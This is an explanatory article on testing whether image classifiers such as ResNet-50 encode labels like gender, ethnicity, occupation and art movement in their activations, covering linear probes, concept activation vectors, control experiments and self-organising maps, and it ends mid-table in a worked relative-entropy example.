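# Testing image classifiers for gender, ethnicity, occupation and art style in their internal activations

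## What it means for a label to be present inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "volleyball" or "Siberian husky". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their scores in stages called layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the numbers it produces for a picture are its activations. Researchers have tested whether activations also contain information about labels that nobody trained the classifier to give: the gender or ethnicity of a person in the picture, that person's occupation, or the art movement of a painting. The results need careful interpretation because a label may be easy to recover from the activations even if the classifier doesn't use it, and because the pictures used to represent a label such as "CEO" may share features unrelated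 to the job.

Much of this work starts from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose best-known version has 1,000 classes. Only three of those classes, scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, are kinds of people. But Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the faces in all 1,431,093 images for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* and found at least one face in 17% of them. The share was above 90% for "volleyball" and "military uniform" and under 2% for the bird classes. A network trained on these images therefore processes many pictures of people without receiving labels for their gender or ethnicity, and researchers have to measure whether its activations distinguish people by these attributes anyway.

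### From a photograph to class scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. To classify a photograph of a woman walking a husky, the program crops it to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 × 7 pixels across the three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero, to get a single activation. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. The activations for one filter over the whole picture form a grid called a feature map, with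 high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) calls each position in that grid a neuron. Because the network uses the same weights on every part of the picture, it can detect a pattern wherever it appears.

A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the height and width of the maps. Sixteen residual blocks follow, arranged in four groups. Each block passes its input through a short stack of filters and adds the result back to that input. The maps become smaller and more numerous from one group to the next.

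| Stage of ResNet-50 | Height × width × number of maps | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First filters | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Residual blocks, group 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Residual blocks, group 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Residual blocks, group 3 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Residual blocks, group 4 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average pooling (penultimate layer) | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 |
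| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The network averages each of its last 2,048 maps, and the resulting 2,048 numbers are the penultimate layer. The final layer computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of these numbers, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network has no output for the woman, and if it classifies the image correctly, "Siberian husky" gets the highest probability.

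To look for a label in a layer's activations, researchers first flatten them, writing the layer's block of numbers as one vector. A layer with c maps (or channels) of width w and height h gives a vector of m = w × h × c numbers (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017). After the first residual block, the vector has 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816 numbers. Their order is arbitrary but must be the same for every photograph, so that the 5,000th number always comes from the same filter at the same place. Researchers can then treat a photograph as a point in a space of 802,816 dimensions and a collection of photographs as a cloud of points.

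Vectors this long are hard to work with. Krug and Stober wanted to sort faces into 126 groups using a classifier with one weight for each pair of activation and group. At this layer they would have needed 101,154,816 weights, and they had at most 128 photographs per group to fit them with. So they shrank every map to at most 8 × 8 before flattening. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) went further with ResNet-50 and averaged each map to a single number. This leaves 256 numbers at the same layer but discards all information about position in the picture. A claim that a layer carries a label is therefore always a claim about a particular way of turning its activations into a vector.

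### What a concept label is

Researchers supply the concept they want to test for as a set of pictures. Kim and colleagues define a concept by choosing examples that represent it or by using a dataset already labelled for it. The examples can come from outside the classifier's training data, and the label need not be one of its classes. For some of their tests, they used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) counts as a concept any notion that natural language can describe and that can be attached to an input as an extra label. Most studies use yes-or-no labels, though some use several categories, a continuous value or an outline of the region where the concept appears.

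Some concept labels, such as "red" or "striped", name visible properties that people can check by looking at part of the image. Gender, occupation and artistic school instead describe a person, sometimes one outside the picture, such as the painter, and no region of the image settles whether the label applies. The image contains features that go with the label with varying reliability, such as hair, clothing, an office background or a way of handling paint. If most pictures in a "CEO" folder show men in suits, a test that finds "CEO" in the activations may have detected suits or men instead.

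It also matters who assigned the labels. Krug and Stober's study uses FairFace, a face dataset that gives every photograph one of seven race labels, one of nine age brackets and one of two genders, which makes 126 groups. None of these labels is an ImageNet class. A result about "Middle Eastern" in such a study describes the pictures with that label in FairFace, and it applies to people in general only as far as the labels and the choice of pictures allow.

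### Encoded, arranged, used

"The network represents gender" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A label can be present in the sense that the activations encode it, meaning that a simple classifier can recover the label for new pictures from the activations alone. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. They train the probe on labelled examples (the probe dataset) while keeping the network under study (the base classifier) fixed.

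Without the word "simple" in that definition, the question would be trivial. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, so no layer can contain information about the photograph that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. Depth changes how easily a weighted sum can extract the information. When they trained probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from ResNet-50, the probe on the raw pixels was wrong on 99% of images held out of the probes' training, and the probe after the last residual block was wrong on 31%.

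The "not met before" condition guards against memorisation, because a probe with far more weights than pictures can fit almost any labelling of its training examples. Krug and Stober's probes separated the 126 groups very well on the training photographs in the middle layers of ResNet-50, but poorly on held-out photographs. They take this as a sign that the groups are encoded, though not in a form general enough for a linear probe. Under the stricter definition, the result is weak evidence that the groups are present. But Krug and Stober are right that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing, since later layers are non-linear and could combine activations in ways a single weighted sum cannot.

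A label's examples can form a single tight cluster in the space of activations, lie in several separate clusters, or blend gradually into their neighbours, as one might expect of age. A probe may read labels with different arrangements equally well, so its accuracy is of little use for telling these arrangements apart. Researchers instead map the activations, for example with a self-organising map, which is a grid of units trained so that similar activation vectors land close together. They then compare where the labelled examples fall on the map with where the whole dataset falls.

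Finally there is the question whether the base classifier uses the label, in the sense that changing it in the activations would change the answer. Here the penultimate layer makes a convenient case because the arithmetic is so simple. Write **a** for the 2,048 activations. The score of class k is

s_k = **w**_k · **a** + b_k,

where **w**_k holds that class's weights and b_k is a constant. Suppose the activations of women and men differ along some direction **v**. A small step of size ε along **v** changes the score by ε(**w**_k · **v**), and if **w**_k and **v** are perpendicular, that is zero. The layer has 2,048 activations and feeds only 1,000 scores, so there must be at least 1,048 independent directions along which the activations can move without altering any score at all. A label that lay along one of them would be perfectly readable and would make no difference to the output. Nothing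 guarantees that gender or ethnicity lies there, of course. But a probe cannot tell, because it never looks at the weights **w**_k.

Testing whether a classifier uses a label's information has to involve the rest of the network. In the best-known test, Kim and colleagues shift the activations of a class's images slightly in the direction of a concept. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of those images whose class score goes up. Other tests remove the label's information from the activations, or alter the picture, and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

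### From single units to "realist painter"

Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016. They mostly considered probing for the classifier's own classes, but said that a probe would work just as well with another set of labels.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues examined the network one unit at a time, where a unit is one filter and its feature map. They collected images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours) and compared the regions where each unit was most active with the regions that carried each label. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap of the two regions exceeded 4% of their combined area. Most detectors in the early layers were for colours and textures, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the late layers.

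In one of their experiments, they took the 256 units of a late layer in AlexNet, an older classifier, and randomly rotated the space of activations so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. But the rotation is reversible and loses no information, so a linear probe could do exactly as well after it as before. A concept can therefore be available in a layer whether or not any single unit stands for it.

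In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned weights for combinations of filters. Most concepts needed several filters, and a filter often helped represent several concepts. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as the best single filter. For most categories of concept, accuracy at detecting whether a concept occurred in an image levelled off at about 50 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of filters also suggests that concepts share them, since a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things to tell apart in a photograph.

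By then Kim and colleagues had extended the method to any label for which a user could supply pictures. From the pictures, they derived a concept activation vector (CAV), the direction in a layer's activation space that separates examples of the concept from other images. They tested gender, race and "CEO", as well as "striped" and "red", on two widely used classifiers that had none of these as classes.

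The labels "female person" and "realist painter" come from d'Aquin (2023), *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*. He wanted a method that would work for abstract concepts in any kind of network. He tested for gender and ethnicity in an image network, a smaller ResNet retrained to estimate people's ages from photographs. He tested for art movements in a different network, which predicted from painters' biographies whether a major museum shows their work. The paper therefore has no result on whether an image classifier encodes realism.

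### Why researchers run these tests

The most common reason to test for these labels is to audit for bias. Most developers build a vision system by taking a network that someone else has trained, keeping most of its layers and training a small new part on top. The new part can then use any information that is easy to read from the old layers. An audit of the old network's answers could miss information about gender, for example, because ImageNet's classes do not include it.

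What such an audit establishes depends on how bias is defined. Krug and Stober treat activations that differ between groups as a sign of bias, but add that whether the bias is harmful depends on the task. A lender should not be able to tell the groups apart, while a system that suggests medical treatment may need to. For D'Aquin, bias is the use of information that should be irrelevant to the decision. This seems closer to what people object to, but it is harder to show because a probe alone is not enough.

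Researchers also look for shortcuts, which are features that often appear with a class in the training images but don't define it. Faces are an obvious candidate in ImageNet because they are common in pictures of volleyball and rare in pictures of birds. Yang and colleagues tested this by training and evaluating a range of networks on images with every face blurred. The share of images for which the correct class was among the top five guesses fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Faces themselves seem to matter little for most classes, but the blurring left bodies and clothes visible, and those may work equally well as shortcuts.

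Some people want to know what a network has learned, or have to show it to a regulator. Schwalbe, who wrote her review at a car-parts manufacturer, points to the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, which counts manual inspection of an algorithm as an important safety measure. Her example is a pedestrian detector whose output does not identify heads or legs. An engineer may still want evidence that its layers encode them. In this case, failing to find a label would cause concern.

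## Linear probes and concept activation vectors

An auditor would start by training a linear probe to test whether a network's activations reveal gender, as would an engineer testing for heads and legs. Training a probe takes little compute, but it can score highly for reasons that have little to do with the network, so most of the effort goes into ruling those reasons out.

### From example pictures to a vector

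Researchers begin with positive pictures, which show the concept, and negative pictures, which don't. There are usually few positives. A typical concept in Broden, the collection of labelled images from the Network Dissection work, has about 50 examples, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) tested different numbers of examples on three networks and recommends at least 60. Negatives are easier to find because they can come from any large photo collection.

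The next step is to run every picture through the base classifier and save the activations of one layer. Researchers often average each feature map into one number before saving, which leaves 2,048 numbers at the end of ResNet-50. Newer networks have far more activations before averaging. Schmalwasser and colleagues counted 1,049,600 in the last layer of EVA-02-L/14.

Then they fit a linear classifier. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations **a** into a probability that the picture shows the concept:

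p(**a**) = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Give each training picture i a label y_i of 1 if it is a positive and 0 if it is a negative. Fitting the probe means finding the weights **w** and the constant b that minimise

−Σ_i [ y_i log p(**a**_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p(**a**_i)) ] + λ‖**w**‖².

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large weights. Without it, once the probe separated the two sets perfectly, training could keep lowering the sum by scaling up the weights indefinitely.

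Where **w** · **a** + b = 0, the probability is exactly one half. These points form the boundary, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. If **a** and **a′** both lie on the boundary, then **w** · (**a** − **a′**) = 0, so **w** is perpendicular to every direction within it. The concept activation vector is **w** scaled to length one,

**v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖,

and it points towards the positives. With only two activations, for instance, a probe might have **w** = (3, 4) and b = −5, which gives **v** = (0.6, 0.8). A picture with activations (2, 1) gets a weighted sum of 5 and a probability of 0.993, and it lies 5/‖**w**‖ = 1 unit from the boundary on the concept side.

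Finally, the researchers test the probe on images that were not used to train it. Kim and colleagues held out a set one third the size of the training set and reported accuracy. Accuracy is misleading when the positive and negative sets differ in size. With 300 negatives and 30 positives, a probe that labeled every image negative would be 91% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, which is 0.5 for a probe that performs at chance.

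Fitting a single linear classifier to a layer's activations produces both the probe and the concept activation vector. The probe's score on held-out data is evidence about whether the layer encodes the label. Tests such as the TCAV score use the vector to assess whether the image classifier uses the concept in its predictions.

### How the negatives change the question

Kim and colleagues use random pictures as negatives for a basic CAV. This is a poor choice for "female person" because most ImageNet images contain no face. A probe could separate photographs of women from random ImageNet photographs by detecting people, so its high accuracy would not be evidence about gender. Photographs of men are better negatives because detecting people does not help separate them from photographs of women.

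A CAV fitted to separate concept C from concept D is a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions when each is fitted against random pictures. A relative CAV isolates the difference between them. The method extends to more than two concepts. To get a vector for "striped" among textures, they used striped pictures as positives and both dotted and meshed pictures as negatives.

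A relative CAV for women against men is more precise than one fitted against random pictures, but it also assigns a position to every picture, including one of an empty beach, and the fit gives that position no meaning. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector's direction, so a step towards "female" is by construction a step away from "male". Two separate vectors, each fitted against random pictures, could well point partly the same way because both would include whatever marks a person. Neither version is correct in general, but a reported accuracy means little unless the report also says which pictures served as negatives.

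### Accuracy from layer to layer

The procedure works at any layer, so researchers can repeat it across the network. When Kim and colleagues did this, probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for more abstract or complex concepts, such as people and objects, were more accurate in later layers than in earlier ones. They treat the accuracies as a lower bound on what each layer has learned, which seems right, since a better probe or better examples might recover more.

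Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch and, after each pass through the data, computed CAVs for a set of textures at the end of each of the four groups of residual blocks. The early and middle groups were more likely than the last to have learned a texture. "Wave" ranked first among the textures in the first group and 32nd in the last, though "lined" stayed near the top throughout. An audit that probes only the penultimate layer could therefore miss a label that was easy to read halfway through the network. Average probe accuracy jumped whenever the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and so did the classifier's test accuracy.

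### Why training accuracy proves little

Three dots on a sheet of paper, not in a row, can be labeled "yes" or "no" in eight ways, and in every case a straight line can separate the yes dots from the no dots. Four dots can be labeled in 16 ways, and a line can do this for at most 14 of them. In three dimensions, a plane can do it for all 16, provided the four dots don't all lie in one plane.

Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. His argument, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retells it, adds the points one at a time. Each split of the existing points that some boundary through the new point can achieve gives rise to two splits, because tilting the boundary slightly puts the new point on either side. Every other split gives rise to one. Carrying this through for N points in d dimensions, with a boundary that need not pass through the origin, gives

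2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

achievable splits, where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N−1. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that no set of N points allows more. Once d reaches N−1, the bracket contains every term of the binomial expansion and adds up to 2^(N−1). The total is then 2^N, which is every possible labelling. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) states the result for boundaries through the origin, which need one more dimension.

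Suppose a linear probe is trained on 50 photographs of women and 50 of men, each represented by 2,048 pooled activations. If each picture has a target y_i of +1 or −1, the probe matches every target when **w** · **a**_i + b = y_i for all 100 pictures. These 100 equations have 2,049 unknowns, so in general they have infinitely many solutions, whatever the targets are. The probe can therefore produce all 2^100 labellings of these pictures, about 1.3 × 10^30. It can reach 100% training accuracy for women against men, and also for odd file numbers against even ones or for labels assigned by coin flip.

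Adding pictures only slowly reduces the share of labellings a linear probe can fit. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* notes that boundaries through the origin can still achieve half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. The constant b acts as one extra dimension, so a probe can still fit half of all labellings of 4,098 pictures at the pooled layer. With the 802,816 unpooled activations after the first residual block, it can do so for about 1.6 million pictures, more than there are in ImageNet.

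Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, which holds with probability one for several ordinary ways of drawing points at random. Real activations may be confined to a smaller subspace, and then the count depends on the dimension of that subspace. If the 100 photographs varied along only 40 independent directions, a linear probe could no longer fit every labelling. A strong regulariser also limits what the probe can fit in practice. Researchers should still check how well the same probe fits meaningless labels before taking a perfect training score as evidence that the activations encode a label.

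### Controls

Researchers use several controls, and each is aimed at a different innocent explanation for a high score.

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures | Score the probe on pictures kept out of the fit | The probe memorised its training pictures |
| Shuffled labels | Fit the same probe to random labels | The probe can fit almost any labelling |
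| Untrained network | Probe the same architecture with random weights | The label was readable before the network learned anything |
| Raw pixels | Fit the probe to the pixels themselves | The label follows from something simple, such as brightness |
| Smaller probe | Use fewer weights, a stronger penalty or fewer training pictures | The score comes from the probe's own capacity |

Testing a probe on held-out pictures is the minimum, but results from a small test set are noisy. With 100 training pictures and 33 test pictures, a probe that guesses at random between two classes will get at least 22 right (67%) about one time in 25. If someone tests probes on all sixteen residual blocks of a ResNet-50, there is a fair chance that at least one block will reach that accuracy by luck.

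The best-known work on random labels comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a network that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, for 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the real task, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, which can combine activations non-linearly, were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points respectively.

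*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether high accuracy reflects the network or the probe. Two earlier papers give reasons to be careful with it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task as well as anything can. The table returns the tag it saw for the word in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. High control accuracy may therefore require very little beyond access to the word's identity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained network with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, and doesn't measure either one separately.

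Shuffling labels works differently for photographs because, unlike words, they normally occur only once in a dataset. Memorising a photograph's random label can't help a probe classify held-out photographs, so any probe should score about 50% on them. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as tuning the penalty on the test set. The training score on shuffled labels is more informative about the probe's capacity. A closer counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would use several photographs of each person, assign each person a random label, and test the probe on new photographs of the same people. A probe that did well would be recognising individuals, so its accuracy for gender on those people would be suspect.

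An untrained network is a demanding baseline because its random filters still pass on much of the input. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Judged by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to the second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity, which was easier to recover there.

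Pixel baselines matter most for labels with few values. Alain and Bengio's probe on raw pixels failed almost completely, but it had to choose among 1,000 classes. For a yes-or-no label such as "CEO", a linear probe on raw pixels could score well if, for example, the positive examples were all studio portraits with dark backgrounds. A probe on a late layer would then have to beat that score, rather than 50%, to be of interest.

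Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy barely changed, at 97.2%, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. A yes-or-no linear probe has no hidden layer to shrink, so pooling, the regularization penalty and the number of training pictures matter instead. Probes can also be too simple. On the task of predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and the simpler one 89.0%.

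### Probes that rely on correlated features

A probe could pass all of these controls and still respond to something other than the label it is named after. If most of the women in a probe dataset are nurses and most of the men are doctors, a probe for gender can use signs of profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the signs of gender are strong enough to give the right answer.

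Kumar and colleagues consider the easiest case, in which one group of activations depends on the concept alone and predicts it with 100% accuracy, and the rest depend on some other label. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. They show that if the other activations can also separate the examples nearest to the boundary, the probe will give those activations weight, because this widens the gap.

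A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for gender and one for profession, and the pictures fall at these points:

| Pictures | Gender activation | Profession activation |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 |
| Female doctors | 3 | −1 |
| Male doctors | −1 | −1 |
| Male nurses | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the first activation classifies every picture correctly, and the nearest pictures are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights the two activations equally, with **v** = (0.71, 0.71), also classifies them all correctly, but the nearest are 1.41 units away. The second probe is therefore the maximum-margin one, and its "gender" vector represents profession as much as gender. If a new female doctor has activations of 0.5 and −1, the second probe classifies her as a man, while the first classifies her correctly.

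The proof applies to more than maximum-margin probes. Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression without a penalty approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data, under mild conditions and with long enough training. By Cover's result, we should expect the data to be separable whenever there are more activations than pictures. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal whether a probe relies on features correlated with the concept, because random labels have no such correlates.

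To detect it, Kumar and colleagues propose testing the probe on the minority groups, where the correlation does not hold (female doctors and male nurses in the example). They compare its accuracy there with that of a "clean" probe, trained on pictures with a single value of the other label, such as doctors only. If the ordinary probe scores 60% on the minority groups and the clean one 80%, the spuriousness score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. A score of zero means the two probes are equally accurate on these groups.

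Choosing pictures that break the correlation should help a lot with this problem, because the proof needs the correlation to hold among the examples nearest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary when the concept occupies a single activation. But choosing pictures this way works only for correlates that somebody has thought of and labelled, and balancing the dataset as a whole does not guarantee balance near the boundary.

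How much the critique matters also depends on what the probe is for. A lender that must not be able to tell women from men has a problem if a linear probe can do so from its model's activations, whether the probe uses faces or signs of a profession. Held-out accuracy is a valid measure for that purpose. The critique is much more damaging to claims about what the probe's direction represents, and to any later test that moves activations along it.

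The result concerns probes that maximise a margin, but a vector can also be drawn between the averages of two groups. With equal numbers in the four groups above, the average woman is at (2, 0) and the average man at (−2, 0), so the vector between them runs purely along gender. If there are three female nurses for every female doctor, and three male doctors for every male nurse, the averages move to (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and the vector tilts about 18 degrees towards profession. This is better than 45 degrees, but the vector still mixes gender with profession.

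### Other ways to compute the vector

The original TCAV software defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between classes while allowing some errors. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues that SVMs and other classifiers are unsuitable for finding a concept's direction, even when no second label is correlated with the concept. Suppose the concept raises the first of two activations, and the picture's brightness raises both equally. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels out brightness. The classifier's weights are then proportional to (1, −1), although the concept changes only the first activation. The paper calls brightness a distractor and the classifier's weights a filter that suppresses it.

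Their alternative reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. With t for the label, the resulting pattern-based CAV is

**v** ∝ cov(**a**, t) / var(t),

and for a yes-or-no label it points from the average of the negatives to the average of the positives. In the brightness example that direction is (1, 0), as it should be.

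Pahde and colleagues tested this by comparing the activations for the same picture with and without a concept, which gave them the true direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the SVM's, but the SVM separated the pictures better. They conclude that an SVM may be the better choice for deciding whether a picture shows a concept, and that a pattern-based vector is better wherever the direction matters. The same comparison isn't possible for "female person" or "realist painter", because nobody can add either to a photograph without changing anything else.

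FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, also uses averages. It computes the mean activations of all the pictures, positive and negative together, and takes the vector from that mean to the mean of the positives. They show that this matches Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method, if both sets follow Gaussian distributions that spread equally in every direction. They also argue that it should be close to an SVM when there are many more activations than pictures. They admit that the assumptions are strong, and the main evidence for the method is its performance.

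They compared it with an SVM on networks trained on ImageNet, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, and repeated each fit with 30 different random sets. For ResNet-50, computing a vector took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 135 seconds for the SVM. Accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the SVM. The SVM was more accurate on one of the networks, ConvNeXt-XXL, where it scored 0.93 compared with 0.90.

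FastCAV vectors varied less between runs than SVM vectors. In ResNet-50, vectors fitted for the same concept and layer but with different random pictures had an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.82 with FastCAV and 0.40 with SVMs. A similarity of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Part of FastCAV's advantage is built in, since the concept pictures stay the same in every run and only the overall mean moves, while the SVM software also has a random element of its own. Even so, the SVM fits to the same concept pictures differ so much that it is hard to speak of a single direction for a concept.

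Using more random pictures reduces the variation. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, for several ways of computing a CAV, the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, text and tables with between 10 and 300 examples. On tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable vector for a given amount of computing time. They recommend this method, with as many random examples as is practical, when a stable direction is needed.

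### Dependence on the non-concept pictures

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, put these methods into a single framework by treating the vector as a random quantity that depends on which pictures the researcher happens to draw. Write **m**_C for the average activations of n_C concept pictures and **m**_R for those of n_R non-concept pictures. The pattern-based vector is **m**_C − **m**_R. A line of algebra shows that FastCAV is

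n_R / (n_C + n_R) × (**m**_C − **m**_R),

or exactly half the pattern-based vector when the sets are the same size. After scaling to length one, the two methods give the same answer. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, approaches that direction too as the penalty grows. The choice among these three is therefore less important than the variety of names suggests.

Under the same formula, the vector equals, on average, the difference between the concept and non-concept population means, so both means matter equally. If a researcher uses landscapes instead of photographs of men as the non-concept pictures, the average "female person" vector shifts by the difference between the mean activations for men and for landscapes. Schnoor and colleagues describe the choice of non-concept pictures as rather arbitrary and say that earlier work largely overlooked it.

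Their formula for the variance also puts the 1/N result in perspective. The covariance of the pattern-based vector is

Σ_C / n_C + Σ_R / n_R,

where Σ_C and Σ_R describe the spread of activations within each set. Increasing the number of random pictures shrinks only the second term. With 30 concept pictures and equal spreads, going from 30 random pictures to 3,000 cuts the total variance roughly in half, and further random pictures do almost nothing. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept pictures fixed in their analysis, so the first term does not appear there. In practice it can be the larger one, because concept pictures are the scarce ones.

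Schnoor and colleagues tested how bad the dependence could get by acting as an adversary. Using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they manipulated the CAV to raise or lower the classifier's apparent sensitivity to a concept for classes they chose, and the TCAV score changed accordingly. They present this as a worst case and leave the robustness of CAVs in ordinary use for later work. An honest researcher is unlikely to produce such a vector by accident, but someone who reads a published score cannot rule it out without the non-concept pictures.

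Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by refitting the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set of pictures each time. This can detect a CAV that changes with the random pictures chosen, but not a poor choice of picture source, because all the random sets come from the same source.

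## Mapping how a label's examples are arranged in a layer

A concept activation vector gives a label a single direction, no matter how its examples are spread out. Suppose photographs of women form two separate groups in some layer, one of young women and one of old. The vector would point towards the average of the two groups, where there may be no photographs.

D'Aquin uses a self-organising map to look for such arrangements. His method needs a trained network, the dataset it was trained on and labels for the examples.

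### Training the map and counting winners

The map is a 15 × 15 grid of units, 225 in all. Each unit has its own list of weights, as long as the layer's activation vector. D'Aquin runs the whole dataset through the network, saves one layer's activations and trains the map on them without using any labels. At each step, the program takes the activations **a** of one example and finds the unit whose weights are most similar to them, judging by the angle between the two vectors. That unit wins the example. The program then updates the weights **w**_u of every unit u:

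**w**_u ← **w**_u + η h(u) (**a** − **w**_u).

Here η sets the size of the step, and h(u) depends on how far u is from the winner on the grid. D'Aquin uses a "Mexican hat" function for h, which is positive near the winner and slightly negative farther out, so the winner and its neighbours move towards the example and more distant units move away. After many steps, similar activation vectors tend to have neighbouring units as their winners.

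He then keeps the weights fixed, runs the whole dataset through the map again and counts how often each unit wins. He divides these counts by the number of examples to get the base map. To get a label's concept map, he repeats the count on the same grid using only the examples with that label, such as French painters. The two maps should look alike unless the layer separates French painters from the other examples, in which case French painters should be concentrated on units that win for few other examples.

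For convolutional layers, d'Aquin flattens the activations, so the position of a feature in the picture affects which unit the picture is assigned to. Two portraits of the same woman could be assigned to different units because her face is farther to the left in one of them. Position should matter less for tightly cropped faces than for ordinary snapshots. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, warn that position can be a confounding factor, because an animal is still an animal wherever it appears in the picture. They cluster pictures by their activations and leave people to name the clusters. Before clustering, they can reduce each feature map to its maximum, which records the peak strength of a feature, or to its mean, which records how much of it there is. Using the standard deviation as well as the mean distinguishes one strong response from many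 weak ones.

### Relative entropy

To put a number on the difference between the maps, write q_i for the share of the whole dataset that unit i wins and p_i for the share of the label's examples. The relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two maps are identical and grows as the label's examples crowd onto units that are rare in the base map. Units that win none of the label's examples add nothing to the sum. The formula never divides by zero, because the label's examples belong to the dataset and any unit that wins one of them also has a positive q_i.

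Take a map with only four units, which divide the dataset evenly, and a label with 70% of its examples on the first unit:

| Unit | Base share q_i | Label's share p_i | p_i ln(p_i / q_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.09 |

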